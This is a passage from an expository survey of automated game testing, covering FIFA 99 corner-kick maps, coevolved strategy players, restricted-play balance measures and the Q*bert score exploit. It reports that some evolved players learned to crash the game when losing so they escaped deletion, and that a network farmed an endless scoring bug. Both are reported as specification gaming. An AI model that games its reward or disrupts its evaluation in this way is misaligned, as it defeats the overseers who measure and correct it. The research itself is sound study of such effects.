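Southey and Holte had already noticed a flaw in uncertainty sampling. If the attackers score half the time from some spot, the program keeps testing there even after it has found the right answer.

Xiao first tested the methods on an artificial map where the correct answer was known. The map had nine rectangles, with scoring chances from 10 to 90 percent. Uncertainty sampling placed many of its tests in the 50 percent rectangle and found the smallest share of the scoring points. The rule-based method was the fastest to reach a high and stable share. Random sampling also found many scoring points, but it wrongly marked the most non-scoring points as scoring. In artificial maps with ten dimensions, every method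 except BootstrapLV found more of the scoring area than random sampling did.

The active methods had a smaller advantage over random sampling in FIFA 99. With 2,000 corner-kick points, random sampling found about as many scoring points as boosting or the rule-based method. Its weakness was again false alarms. It produced more of them than bagging, uncertainty sampling or the rule-based method. In a scenario with a shooter and a goalkeeper, the rule-based method did best overall, especially in the first 500 points. In a more complicated dribbling scenario, none of the methods improved much, and the five active ones did no better than random sampling.

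Some of the smaller differences in these comparisons could be luck, because Xiao ran each artificial test five times, counted differences as significant at the 10 percent level, and compared the methods at different numbers of points in different experiments. The rule-based method also slowed down as its rules multiplied, because it had to convert them into rules that did not overlap, so it had to stop before the others in the two-dimensional artificial test.

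### The defender who runs away

Southey and colleagues' corner-kick map has a large scoring region centred on the right goalpost. A player who lands the ball there has a better than 40 percent chance of scoring. When the researchers watched these kicks in the game, they saw a nearby defender run away from the ball instead of intercepting it.

A 40 percent chance is far below the 80 goals in 100 runs that Chan and colleagues required, but in professional football only a few corners in a hundred lead to a goal. At 40 percent, a player who wins three corners in a match has a 78 percent chance of scoring from at least one of them. The player only has to choose where the ball lands, so this weakness fits the definition of a sweet spot better than most of the long evolved sequences do.

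Xiao writes that FIFA 99's corner kicks were already well known because many people used them to score, and that some kicks almost always worked. The researchers then used SAGA-ML to find how far the weak area extended and which defender was responsible.

The map still depends on how easy scoring is defined. Xiao drew the corner-kick results twice, first marking points that produced at least four goals in ten attempts, then those that produced at least seven. A fault that raised the chance of a goal from 5 percent to 25 percent would seldom appear on either map, although a designer might well want to know about it.

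### Shooter against goalkeeper

The second scenario of Southey and colleagues has only a shooter and a goalkeeper. Its six dimensions are the two coordinates each of the shooter, the goalkeeper and the point at which the shooter aims. The abstraction layer converts positions into distances and angles for the rule learner. A rule might then be that the chance of scoring is above 70 percent if the shooter is within five metres of the goalkeeper, the angle between them is 30 to 40 degrees, and the goalkeeper is within a metre of the goal's centre.

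SoccerViz shows the shooter's positions as one area and the goalkeeper's as another, because a six-dimensional region cannot be drawn on a flat field all at once. Southey and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that predicts a low chance of scoring when the shooter is in a triangle reaching out into the field and the goalkeeper is near the goal. This could be a hard spot or an ordinary bad shooting position, depending on how hard the designer wants the shot to be.

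In Xiao's version, the game chose the shot, which left four numbers: the distance between the two footballers and three angles. One rule predicted a high chance of scoring from a very sharp angle when the goalkeeper was in certain positions. Xiao thought that scoring was not unreasonable in those cases, though the rule looks suspicious at first.

Xiao then let the attacker dribble in one direction, turn and dribble in another. To save time, Xiao did not have the attacker shoot. Instead, the program used the rules from the shooting scenario to check at each moment whether a shot would probably score. This is a form of retrograde analysis, which reuses the answers for a simple situation in a more complex one. Any mistakes in the shooting rules therefore also affect the dribbling results.

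One dribbling rule was based on 30 tested points and was right for 29 of them. The attacker starts to the right of the right-hand goalpost, runs roughly parallel to the goal line and then cuts sharply towards goal. Replays showed that the goalkeeper sometimes came out to challenge him, then gave up and ran back. If the attacker turned while the goalkeeper was retreating, he had a good chance of scoring.

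The rule allows the first run to be anywhere from 226 to 748 units long, so a player would not have to copy an exact distance. But its success rate was predicted using another set of rules, not measured by counting goals, so someone would have to take the shots in the game to confirm that the trick works.

### Can a player hit the spot?

Southey and colleagues justified testing a limited number of points by arguing that players are unlikely to find a single exploitable pixel and could not hit it reliably. SAGA-ML therefore needs to find only regions large enough for a player to hit repeatedly.

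Xiao built this idea into the grading of the corner-kick rules. Xiao used a large set of test kicks to make a reference map, which divided the target area into a 200-by-200 grid and labelled each cell as scoring or not. A procedure called blurring then filled small holes, joined neighbouring regions and removed any region smaller than 30 cells. Measured against the blurred map, the methods found about 40 percent more of the scoring area and raised about 40 percent fewer false alarms. Part of this gain must come from the grading itself, because blurring removed the small regions that were hardest to find.

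Thirty cells make up 0.075 percent of the target area. If that area were 40 metres on each side, the smallest region kept would cover 1.2 square metres. Xiao set the thirty-cell minimum by hand and did not test how accurately people could aim, so it is unclear whether the minimum matches what players can hit.

A spot can also be worth aiming at even if a player usually misses it. The benefit depends on the average chance of scoring over all the places where the ball lands when the player aims there. For example, corners that land on a tiny spot might always lead to a goal, while those that land around it do so 10 percent of the time. A player who hits the spot once in five attempts would then score from 28 percent of corners, almost three times as many as a player who aims elsewhere.

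Half of the argument, that players may never find the pixel, is weak once players share tricks, since one person's discovery is enough for everyone. Sharing also gives people a reason to practise and lets them pass on visual cues for aiming, though it does not itself make their aim steadier. In FIFA 99, the footballers always started a corner in the same positions if the teams and settings were the same, which would have made practice easier.

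A programmable controller can store a series of inputs and replay them with the same timing. If the aiming control always starts from the same place, the controller can send the ball to nearly the same pixel every time, with only the game's own randomness affecting the result. This weakens the argument that players aim too imprecisely to exploit very small regions. The argument is reasonable for people playing at home with ordinary controllers, but a developer running competitive matches would need to search for much smaller regions or detect programmable controllers.

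### Use at EA

The Alberta group demonstrated its tools at EA's studios in Vancouver and Orlando. *Machine Learning for Semi-Automated Gameplay Analysis*, by Southey, Holte and colleagues, reports that SAGA-ML needed only minor changes to work with FIFA 2004 and played an active role in developing and testing the series. EA's Vancouver studio used both SAGA-ML and SoccerViz.

The researchers suggested several ways developers could use the tools in their daily work. A designer could run a small analysis after each change, or leave a large one running overnight. A team could also test the same set of points on every new version of the game, which would show whether a fix had changed something else. That could be useful given EA's repeated trouble with kick-off goals.

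Southey and colleagues call the adoption "a substantial validation" of their approach. It shows that the developers found the tool worth trying on a current game, and Calgary's papers report no such trial of their method. But the researchers name no fault that EA found or repaired with the tool in FIFA 2004, so its effect on the finished game is unknown. Xiao acknowledges that the tool requires extra design and programming and that someone has to adjust its many thresholds by hand for each new scenario. Electronic Arts' *SEED Applies Machine Learning Research to the Growing Demands of AAA Game* describes later work by the company's research group on automated testing with reinforcement learning and with imitation learning, in which a program learns from examples of people playing.

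### Maps compared with evolved sequences

SAGA-ML can find only what its scenario includes, and someone has to choose the situation, the numbers that describe it and the result to measure. The evolved play in which a winger reaches the ball just before it crosses the goal line depends on a long series of passes and runs. Mapping every such series would require at least one dimension for each input, which would leave SAGA-ML's samples far too sparse. SAGA-ML would also have missed the penalties that Calgary's search won by switching control to another attacker, because SAGA-ML's corner-kick scenario had no button for switching and did not count penalties.

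The genetic algorithm handles long sequences better because it needs to find only a few that work. But it shows little about similar sequences, such as how far a corner kick can stray before the play fails. A developer could combine the methods by evolving a play first and then mapping the effects of small changes to its aim and timing.

Maps are also better than a genetic algorithm for finding hard spots, where scoring is too difficult. If a genetic algorithm fails to score from some position, that position may be a hard spot, or the search may have missed a good play. SAGA-ML tries many points and records both goals and failures, so it can estimate how often a kind of shot succeeds. It can also show several weak regions at once, whereas a genetic algorithm tends to concentrate on the first weakness it finds.

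Neither method lets the simulated player react, because SAGA-ML also fixes the kick or the dribbling directions before the play begins. Southey and colleagues planned to move from fixed actions to policies, and Southey and Holte had begun work on this for role-playing games. In a fight against three monsters, for example, a policy might attack monster A while all three are alive and switch to monster C once A is dead.

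## Strategy games: computer players that look for one plan that always wins

An exploit in a strategy game can decide the whole match. Players make hundreds of choices about what to build, whom to hire and when to attack, but if one plan beats all the others, most of those choices stop mattering. Such a plan is called a dominant strategy. In game theory, the term means a strategy that does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the opponents do. Game designers often use it more loosely, for a plan that wins so often that nobody has a good reason to play differently.

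A game can have a dominant strategy without any coding error. Suppose archers cost the same as foot soldiers and cavalry but always defeat both. A sensible player then hires only archers. Vasyuta, Malitskyi and colleagues write in *Turn-Based Combat Arena* (2026) that people lose interest in the weaker units, and battles come to depend on who has the strong ones. Some tournaments ban tactics like this, but a designer can change the rule that makes them work.

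### Rise of Atlantis

In *Using Genetically Optimized Artificial Intelligence to improve Gameplaying Fun for Strategical Games* (2008), Salge, Lipski and colleagues looked for dominant strategies in a game still in development at the Technical University of Braunschweig. They also looked for inferior choices, which are actions never worth taking.

Rise of Atlantis is a turn-based game set in a pre-industrial world with some fantasy elements. Players explore a map, gather resources, win over settlements and fight each other. They act only through units, which are single heroes or troops of ordinary people. Each turn, every player gives each unit one order, and the server carries out all the orders together. Every person in a troop eats one portion of food and costs one gold piece per turn, while a hero costs 100 gold pieces. Settlements buy and sell goods at prices that depend on supply and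 demand.

The researchers wrote three kinds of computer player:

- **Swarm:** Each unit acts on its own. Motivations such as hunger, loneliness, curiosity, fear and anger add points to the possible orders, and the unit picks an order at random, with more points meaning better odds.
- **Councillor:** Councillors for war, infrastructure, expansion and resources each keep a list of wishes, such as a workshop or more soldiers. The player assigns units and goods to the most important wishes and can save up for expensive ones.
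- **Reactive:** The player looks for situations such as an enemy at the border or a shortage of food, ranks the possible responses by urgency, and turns them into orders.

A computer player tends to reflect the tastes of the people who wrote it. If they think trade is unimportant and leave it out, tuning will never produce a plan based on trade. Salge and colleagues used three different designs to reduce this risk. A separate group of six or seven undergraduates built each one over three months.

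A genetic algorithm then tuned the numbers inside each design, such as how strongly hunger pushes a swarm unit towards a particular order. The search for action sequences in FIFA 99 could score a candidate by its distance from goal, but Salge and colleagues had no formula for the quality of a plan. They let the candidates play each other instead, a method called coevolution:

1. The program creates 128 random candidates.
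2. It picks two at random, has them play a match, and deletes the loser. It repeats this until 32 remain.
3. It makes new candidates from pairs of survivors by crossover and mutation, with about one mutated number in each.
4. When there are 128 candidates again, it returns to step 2.

Each round takes 96 matches, so a candidate plays only one and a half matches on average, and luck strongly affects which candidates survive any one round. Even so, after twenty generations the evolved players did significantly better than the random ones they started from. The researchers stopped the process after about 24 hours of computing.

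### Grain, iron and troops of minus one

One computer player found that it could grow without limit by farming. It hired as many troops as it could and sent them all to harvest grain. The troops ate some of the grain and sold the rest at the nearest settlement, and the computer player used the money to hire more.

The game's designers expected falling prices to prevent this, because villagers with too much grain should pay less for more of it. But grain normally cost two gold pieces, and no price could fall below one. Suppose each person gathers four units of grain per turn (an invented figure), eats one, and sells three at the minimum price of one gold piece each. After one gold piece in wages, that leaves a profit of two per person, however much grain the settlement already has. If hiring someone costs ten gold pieces, spending the profit on hiring increases the workforce by 20 percent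 per turn, doubling it about every four turns.

The fault was a single number in the rules, the minimum price, and the strategy disappeared when the researchers changed it. The strategy combined hiring, harvesting, transport and trade, and would have been tedious for a person to carry out with ever more troops.

In a later run, many of the evolved players hired more troops at the start than they could afford in the long term, which gave them extra resources and protection early on. Salge and colleagues kept this strategy in the game. It was not necessary for winning, and they thought people would enjoy having more to do in the opening turns.

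What the evolved players stopped doing showed which choices were inferior. After the designers made iron more expensive to produce, most of the players gave up iron goods entirely. They also stopped training horses in a version that required a stable first. Exploration seemed better balanced. Most players explored a moderate amount, since they had fewer options if they explored too little and lost units if they explored too much.

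The matches also showed that the game was too long. They lasted 300 turns on average, which would take a person ten hours at two minutes per turn. Early buildings and tools in particular took too long to produce.

Some of the evolved players learned to crash the game. A candidate that lost a match was deleted, so one that crashed the game when it was losing had a better chance of surviving. One method began with starving a hero. A hungry hero works badly, and one close to death could recruit a troop of zero people. If that troop then lost a person, its size became −1. The game removed a troop only when its size reached exactly zero, so this one could not die. It kept producing food and gold every turn and crashed the game when it fought.

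This was an ordinary coding error, but human playtesters would probably have missed it because they avoid starving their heroes. Salge and colleagues say that none of the strategies had been obvious in an earlier, superficial test with people.

The swarm player was the best at finding both strategies and bugs, although it was the simplest. It ran faster, so it went through more generations in the same time, and it was easier to adapt when the rules changed. Many of the other two players' decisions were fixed in their code, so the genetic algorithm could not change them. The paper does not list which player found which fault, so it is hard to tell how much the researchers gained by building all three players.

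They also had people play the game before and after the changes, and they report that it became more fun. They don't give the number of participants or any ratings, so this is much weaker evidence than the faults themselves.

### Restricted play

Salge and colleagues identified inferior choices by counting how often the computer players made each one. This can mislead, because a rare choice may be essential. Chess players move their knights far more often than their kings, but a player who could never move the king would soon lose.

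Jaffe, Miller and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluating Competitive Game Balance with Restricted Play*, proposed measuring a move by what happens without it. Two equally strong players compete, but one has to obey a restriction, such as never using cavalry. The opponent knows about the restriction and can take advantage of it. The result is

value of restricted play = share of games won + ½ × share of games tied

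If the game is fair and the restricted player still scores 50 percent, it did not need the forbidden move. A score near zero means that the player depends on that move.

A restriction can also force a player to use a move whenever possible, or limit how the player chooses its moves. A greedy player looks only one step ahead, and a random player picks moves at random. Another restriction hides the opponent's actions for the first part of the game, which tests whether a player can win with a plan fixed in advance.

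Here are some invented results for a fair strategy game without ties, with 1,000 games per row:

| Restriction on one player | Games won |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Never hires cavalry | 49% |
| Never hires archers | 9% |
| Looks only one turn ahead | 14% |
| Chooses every order at random | 2% |
| Hires only archers and always attacks the nearest enemy | 47% |

A beginner could learn the policy in the last row in a minute, and it wins almost half the time even though the opponent knows exactly what it will do and may use every unit in the game. Most fixed plans do much worse against an informed opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who must always choose rock loses every round against an opponent who knows this.

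If the random player also won 47 percent of games, the archers would not be especially strong, and the game would mostly be luck.

The low score without archers shows that they are important, but not that they are too strong, since some games are designed around one essential piece. The cavalry result is also ambiguous. With 1,000 games, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so 49 percent is no measurable loss. Cavalry may be useless, or another unit may do the same job as well. Two overpowered units could each make up for the other's absence, so a designer would have to forbid both at once to notice the problem.

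Jaffe and colleagues tried the method on Monsters Divided, a card game for teaching fractions. Players choose from red, green and blue monster cards, each with a fraction, and can change a fraction with a power card. The colours decide whether the highest fraction, the lowest, or the one closest to one half wins the round. The game was small enough for their tool to calculate the best play exactly.

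In a version with a power card that added ½, a player who never used the green monster scored 13.5 percent, while players who gave up red or blue instead scored under 8 percent. Green was therefore the weakest of the three, and the designers worked out that it could not beat red even with the power card.

Another version had a card that multiplied a fraction by ⅔. A player who never used it on their own monster still scored 47.4 percent, so that use of the card was nearly worthless. Random play scored 12 percent, which the designers thought was too high. They went through about twenty versions like this before they considered the set of cards ready for human playtesters.

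Most strategy games are too large to solve exactly. For these, Jaffe's dissertation, *Understanding Game Balance with Quantitative Methods*, suggests Monte Carlo tree search. This algorithm estimates how good a move is by simulating many games that follow it, and it simulates more games for moves that have done well so far. However, with this method a simple policy may win only because the opposing program is too weak to find the right reply.

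### A dominant plan in Werewolf

In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) report a dominant plan they encountered while preparing an eight-player version of the party game Werewolf to test language models. Two players are secretly werewolves, who choose someone to kill each night. The other six are villagers, who vote each day on whom to exile. Among the villagers, the Seer learns one player's role every night, and the Doctor protects one player from attack.

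The researchers had one language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, play all eight roles. A strong plan soon emerged for the village: the Seer tells everyone who they are at once, and the Doctor protects the Seer every night. The werewolves then have great difficulty stopping the Seer from exposing them. The researchers changed the rules in stages and ran 500 games with each set:

| Rules | Village wins |
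|---|---|
| Original rules | 73.4% |
| The Doctor cannot protect themselves | 72.4% |
| Also, tied votes remove nobody, and the order of speaking and voting is fixed | 60.6% |
| Also, the Doctor cannot protect the same player two nights in a row, and the order rotates | 56.7% |

The final rules are clearly fairer, but the results are weaker evidence that the Seer and Doctor caused the imbalance. The researchers added the rule that breaks up their plan only in the last stage, together with the rotating order. Combined, these two changes lowered the village's share by 3.9 points, which is less than the 4.3-point margin of error on each measurement. Most of the improvement came one stage earlier, from the changes to tied votes and playing order. To separate the causes, the researchers could use restricted play, keeping the original rules and only forbidding the Doctor to protect the same player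 twice in a row.

### Card decks that beat each other

In competitive card games, much of the strategy is choosing a deck before the match. A dominant deck is one that no other deck beats. In *From Rules to Nash Equilibria*, Ramos and Soria (2026) looked for such a deck among 14 types in the Pokémon Trading Card Game, using tournament results from January and February 2026.

Ramos and Soria calculated a Nash equilibrium, which here is a mixture of decks that no single deck can beat on average. If one deck had at least an even chance against every other, playing it all the time would be an equilibrium. They averaged the two records of each match-up so that one side's gain equalled the other's loss, then tested every possible combination of the 14 decks. They found only one equilibrium in which both players use the same mixture, and it contained seven decks, so on these figures no deck was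 dominant.

The most popular deck, Dragapult, was not in the mixture. It made up 15.5 percent of the field but had an expected win rate of 46.7 percent. Grimmsnarl made up 5.1 percent of the field and had an expected win rate of 52.7 percent. It beat Dragapult but lost heavily to another deck, Mega Absol.

The exact mixture is uncertain because the win rates come from a limited number of games. When Ramos and Soria varied the win rates within their margins of error 10,000 times, the mixture contained the same set of decks in only 2.1 percent of the trials. Dragapult was still excluded in 77.9 percent of them, so its exclusion is fairly reliable but not certain.

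A ranking by average strength can make a deck look dominant when it isn't. In the digital card game Hearthstone, *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rated the Treant Druid deck well above the rest. But a comparison of match-ups between nine categories of deck showed that Aggro Paladin, which had a lower overall rating, was an effective counter to Treant Druid, and that none of the nine categories was dominated. A designer who looked only at the ratings might have weakened a deck that players could already counter.

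### Tuning the numbers

Other recent work looks for rule settings that keep a game fair. *RuleSmith* (2026) uses language models to balance CivMini, a small game in which an empire fights nomads on a seven-by-seven grid. Twelve numbers in the rules can change, including damage, production costs and the starting resources, which gives about 19 billion combinations. For each combination it tries, the program runs 16 to 64 games between two language-model players and calculates

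imbalance = |empire's win rate − ½| + |nomads' win rate − ½| + ½ × share of draws

An optimisation algorithm uses the results to choose the next combination. Three separate searches all found rules under which the two sides won about equally often, and the balance held in further tests of 200 and 300 games.

Equal win rates do not rule out a dominant strategy, though. If the empire and the nomads each have one plan that is better than all their others, each side can win half the games while every match looks the same. Restricted play would reveal this, because a player limited to that one plan would win as often as an unrestricted player.

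Mukai, Kato and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Balance Break?*, search for the point where a game stops being fair. In their example, a character has adjustable attack power and speed, and designers accept any win rate from 40 to 60 percent. Their program, BBExplorer, changes such attributes in several directions at once. It first tests each new setting with a few games, then plays more games with the promising ones, and takes smaller steps as it approaches the limit. It worked well with few adjustable numbers and remained effective with more of them in Generals, a real-time strategy game.

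Developers can keep the settings found near the limit and retest them after every update. A similar search in Rise of Atlantis might have shown how high the minimum grain price could go before farming became the dominant strategy. But BBExplorer keeps the opponent's setup fixed during a search, so it may report that a character is too strong even though players could learn to beat it.

### Would people win with the same plan?

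A program may rely on skill that people don't have. In *AlphaDefect*, Chen, Yu and Komiyama (2026) trained programs to play Slay the Spire 2, a single-player card game, at its highest standard difficulty. Without searching ahead, the programs won 62 to 77 percent of their runs, depending on the character. People of all skill levels won 11 to 20 percent of the runs they uploaded. Each program had trained on at least 1.3 billion decisions, enough for more than 1.5 million full runs. A developer who used a program's win rate to set the difficulty would make the game far too hard for most people.

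A weak program causes the opposite problem. In *RuleSmith*, the game engine ensures that the language models' moves are legal, but not that they are good. A plan that beats these models may lose to a person who thinks further ahead.

Jaffe's answer was to match the program's skill to that of the game's intended players, without requiring it to play in the same style. The designer picks a typical player and adjusts the program's computing time until the two win equally often. This is a sensible starting point, but two players can be equally strong overall and still differ in what they find easy. A program can manage hundreds of troops without getting bored, while a person may be better at guessing what an opponent is planning.

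The objection is weaker when the winning plan is simple. Anyone can follow the archer policy in the invented table, and the grain strategy needs patience more than skill. Turn-based games also avoid the timing problem that made many of the FIFA 99 sequences hard to repeat. If a plan needs thousands of precise calculations, a designer can reasonably leave it in the game unless people start using it.

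Testing with people is the most direct check, but it has produced little evidence so far. *RuleSmith* includes small human studies that offer preliminary support for its balanced rules. Shields, Mawhorter and colleagues (2022), in *Searching for Balanced 2D Brawler Games*, used a program to design fighting games and then asked people to play them. The games met the program's measure of balance when people played, but meeting it did not necessarily give players the experience the researchers expected.

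## Q*bert: an exploit found by a program built to maximise its score

*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018), a study from the University of Freiburg, compared two ways of training neural networks on eight old Atari games. One method dated from the 1970s, and the other was a more elaborate one that the AI company OpenAI had published in 2017. Unlike the Calgary, Alberta and Braunschweig groups, the Freiburg researchers were not looking for faults in games, but while training a network on Q*bert, the older method found a bug that let the score climb without end.

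The player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing the colour of each one, and completes the round when all of them have the right colour. Arcade History's *Q*bert [Model PB5360]* describes the version that Parker Brothers published in 1983 for the Atari 2600 home console. Its pyramid has six rows, and the player earns 25 points per cube and a bonus of 3,100 points per round. The player starts with four lives and loses one by falling off the pyramid or meeting certain enemies. One enemy, Coily, is a snake that chases the player's character. To get rid of him, the player waits at the edge until he is close and then hops onto a flying disk. Coily jumps after the character and falls into space, which earns the player 500 points.

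### How the evolution strategy works

A neural network is a large formula whose adjustable numbers, called weights, determine what it computes. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained one with about 1.7 million weights. It took four recent screen images, reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and computed a value for each possible joystick action. The program performed the action with the highest value and held it for four frames. The network was therefore a policy, meaning that it chose actions based on the screen instead of following a fixed list of joystick actions.

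An evolution strategy keeps a single set of weights, θ, and improves it in rounds:

1. The program makes 798 copies of the network and adds random noise to every weight. Copy *i* has the weights θ + σε*ᵢ*, where ε*ᵢ* is a list of random numbers from a bell curve and σ sets the size of the changes.
2. Each copy plays one game, and its result is the total number of points.
3. The program ranks the copies and keeps the noise of the best 50.
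4. It adds a weighted average of that noise to the old weights and returns to step 1.

As a formula, with ε₁ belonging to the best copy, ε₂ to the second best, and so on, the update is

θ(new) = θ(old) + σ × (*w*₁ε₁ + *w*₂ε₂ + … + *w*₅₀ε₅₀)

*wᵢ* = (log 50.5 − log *i*) ÷ (the sum of log 50.5 − log *j* for *j* = 1 to 50)

The best copy counts for 8.2 percent of the average, the tenth best for 3.4 percent and the fiftieth for 0.02 percent.

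Here is one round for an invented network with a single weight of 0.50. The program makes four copies, keeps the best two, and uses σ = 0.1.

| Copy | Noise | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | 0.60 | 300 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.45 | 900 |
| C | +0.2 | 0.52 | 500 |
| D | −1.2 | 0.38 | 100 |

With two copies to keep, the formula gives B a share of 0.80 and C a share of 0.20. The weight changes by 0.1 × (0.80 × −0.5 + 0.20 × 0.2) = −0.036, so the next round starts from 0.464.

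The new weight depends only on how the copies rank, so it would have been the same if B had scored a million points. A single copy that finds a high-scoring bug therefore changes the network only a little, and many copies have to find the bug before the network exploits it regularly.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained each network on 400 processors for 10 hours. They reserved one processor for measuring the current network, and the other 399 each tested two copies per round. A game could last up to 25,000 decisions, or about 28 minutes at the console's normal speed.

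Some choices in the program's design favoured endless loops. The program added up points without discounting later ones. Researchers sometimes clip rewards so that large and small gains count equally, but this program used the full values, so getting rid of Coily was worth as much as colouring 20 cubes.

### The scores

They trained three networks with each method and had every trained network play 30 games, each beginning with a random wait of up to 30 steps. These are the mean scores, followed by the spread across the 30 games:

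| Network | 1970s strategy | OpenAI's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 ± 433,050 | 12,775 ± 0 |
| Middle | 16,673 ± 6 | 5,075 ± 0 |
| Worst | 5,137 ± 4,094 | 4,300 ± 0 |

The mean of 263,242 combines a few very high scores with many low ones. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that the network using the endless bug scored close to a million points when it succeeded, but ended 22 of its 30 games with a low score. Eight games at 970,000 points and 22 at 6,000 would produce almost exactly the mean and spread in the table. The same network played every game, so a slightly different start was enough to make it miss the bug.

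### Luring Coily over the edge

The strategy found two exploits in the game. In one, instead of completing the first pyramid, the network let the snake, Coily, come close and then jumped off the edge without a disk. Coily followed, the game awarded the points for killing him, and the network repeated this with the next snake.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues at first thought that the program lost a life with each jump but scored enough points for Coily to earn a new one. The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game* repeated this explanation. But according to Atari's manual, players earn extra lives by completing rounds, not by scoring points. In the July 2018 version of their paper, they corrected the explanation, saying that the game, for an unknown reason, doesn't count the jump as a lost life. They also acknowledged that the bug was already known.

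A player had found nearly the same trick. Atari Compendium's *Q*BERT*, a catalogue of the game's oddities, credits Tom E. Swingle with jumping off the top of the pyramid to the right while Coily is close behind. The player doesn't lose a life this way either, and a patient player can stay on the first pyramid and use the trick to pass 100,000 points, where the score counter resets to zero. In the network's version, the jump is to the left, from the left-hand cube just below the top.

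### The pyramid that kept paying

The other exploit began when the network completed the first pyramid by a particular sequence of moves. The cubes then kept blinking and the score kept rising while the character hopped around, apparently at random, when the game should have awarded the bonus and moved on to the next round. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) puts the previous best result at around 24,000 points. The exploit scored nearly a million, so the counter passed 99,999 and restarted about nine times, and the game ended only because of the researchers' time limit.

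The network had played on an emulator, a program that imitates the console on a modern computer. Some players suspected that the emulator caused the bug, including one in a discussion that LS650 (2018) started on the AtariAge forum. Within about a month, a user called gsampson35 had reproduced the bug on his own console. In a thread that mckafka99 (2018) had opened, he explained that the bug appears if the player follows the network's moves, pauses for a split second when the round ends, and then starts moving. According to the Atari Compendium, the same moves without the pause bring out a red Coily, and the next round begins as usual.

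The BBC reported that no human player was believed to have found the tricks. This was wrong about luring Coily, and probably about the blinking cubes too. In the thread started by mckafka99, a user called FujiSkunk recalled seeing the blinking bug many times but being unable to trigger it reliably. FujiSkunk used to pull on the joystick while the bonus was counting up, to get an early start on the next round. The character would then fall off the bottom of the pyramid and die, and FujiSkunk never noticed the extra points. Memories posted after the news are weak evidence that someone had seen the same bug, though this one includes plausible details. Most people have no reason to touch the joystick during the bonus, whereas the network chose an action at every step.

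### Has anyone explained the bug?

Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, told the BBC that the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right" but that he doubted it would occur in the arcade version. He also said that he didn't know the code of the home version, which Dave Hampton had programmed. If the bug exists only in the home version, it is less surprising than Lehman and colleagues suggest that the original developers were unaware of it after decades of play.

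The most detailed explanation comes from the forum user ChildOfCv, who added it to the thread begun by LS650 in July 2020. The game keeps a list of the horizontal positions of objects coming down the pyramid, with an entry for each row below the top. The timer for the end-of-round bonus is stored directly after this list in memory. Coily occasionally moves two squares at once because of another bug. In the network's game, the round ended with Coily just above the bottom row, so a double move would have taken him to row seven of a six-row pyramid. The game would then have written his position over the timer. If this happened repeatedly, the timer would never reach zero and the round would never end.

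This would also explain why Coily disappears from the screen, and it fits FujiSkunk's recollection that Coily was always on the pyramid when the bug appeared. But ChildOfCv called it a theory and had not yet examined the console's memory while the bug was running. Nobody seems to have confirmed it since.

### A bad measure or a hidden bug?

Lehman and colleagues collected 32 stories from researchers whose evolutionary programs had surprised them. They distinguish between misspecified fitness functions, which reward something other than what the researcher wanted, and unintended debugging, in which a search exposes an unknown fault in software or hardware.

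Karl Sims ran into both problems in the 1990s while evolving virtual creatures. He wanted them to walk and scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, because falling is fast. The simulated physics was working correctly, so the fault was in the measure. When he evolved swimmers, some reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts. The twitching made errors build up in the simulator's calculations, so this time the simulator needed repair.

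Lehman and colleagues class both Q*bert exploits as unintended debugging. The blinking pyramid clearly belongs there. If the researchers' first explanation had been right, luring Coily would instead have been a misspecified fitness function, because the game would have been following its own rules and the score would simply have rewarded a dull loop. Under the corrected explanation, it is a bug too. If the player lost a life with every jump, four lives would allow only four jumps on the first pyramid, for 2,000 points, which is less than the bonus for completing the round.

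Alien, another game in the same experiments, gives a clearer example of a bad measure. The network picked up an item that made it invincible for a while, then went to where new enemies appear and killed them for points. Chrabaszcz and colleagues mention no bug there, but they note that large rewards sometimes drew their networks away from the main aim of a game.

The two categories overlap, because a search will exploit a bug only if the fitness function rewards it. Asking which repair would stop the behaviour helps to tell them apart. Correcting the code would end both pyramid tricks, but in Alien someone would have to change what earns points. In all these games, the fitness function was the game's own score, which the designers chose to give players a goal. A badly chosen score can therefore mislead people as well as programs, and Swingle's trick also appeals to human players who want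 a high score and can tolerate boredom.

### Training a player and testing a game

For someone training a network to play well, the blinking pyramid is a failure. In its highest-scoring games, the network never left the first round, so its score is a poor measure of its skill. Comparing the best networks by mean score would make the 1970s strategy look 20 times better than OpenAI's because of one programming error. Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared the methods with a test based on ranks, which reduces the effect of a few enormous scores. But they also listed the exploits among their paper's contributions, as evidence of what the simpler strategy could find.

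For someone testing the game, the same result is a success because the program has exposed a serious bug and recorded how to reach it. A programmer can start looking for the cause even if the network usually fails to repeat the exploit. With eight successes in 30 games, the network would have fallen far short of the 80 in 100 that the Calgary group required in FIFA 99. Its success rate measures how easily a different start disrupted this network, not how hard the bug is to reproduce for a person who knows about the pause.

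The person training the network could end each game after the first pyramid, or reward something other than points, without fixing the bug. A developer would fix the game itself and could leave the scoring alone. Lehman and colleagues describe a similar repair to NERO, a 2005 game whose evolving robots began to wiggle up vertical walls instead of walking around them. The cause was a little-known bug in the game engine, which the developers had to work around before release. Lehman and colleagues also describe how Robert Feldt tried to evolve an aircraft braking system in 1997 and instead exposed an overflow error in his simulator. This led him to propose using evolution to test software.

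A program that only maximises its score is still a limited tester, because nothing steers it towards faults that earn no points. The Atari Compendium lists several such faults, including one that leaves a piece of the character on the screen after he jumps off the bottom row. The search can also get stuck on mediocre play and leave most of a game unexplored. In the submarine game Seaquest, most of the networks dived to the sea floor and fired left and right until they ran out of oxygen.

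Someone also has to recognise the exploit. A score near a million stands out, but luring Coily earns only 500 points at a time, and the total could look like the result of good play. The Freiburg researchers watched their networks play and saw the character repeatedly jump off the pyramid.

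## Combat and shooting games: agents rewarded for reaching new situations

Since 2019, several research groups have searched for faults that earn no points by building agents, programs that act in a game on their own, and rewarding them for reaching situations they have seldom or never met. The researchers don't tell these agents what a fault looks like. The agents go wherever they can, and automatic checks, or people studying the records afterwards, identify the faults.

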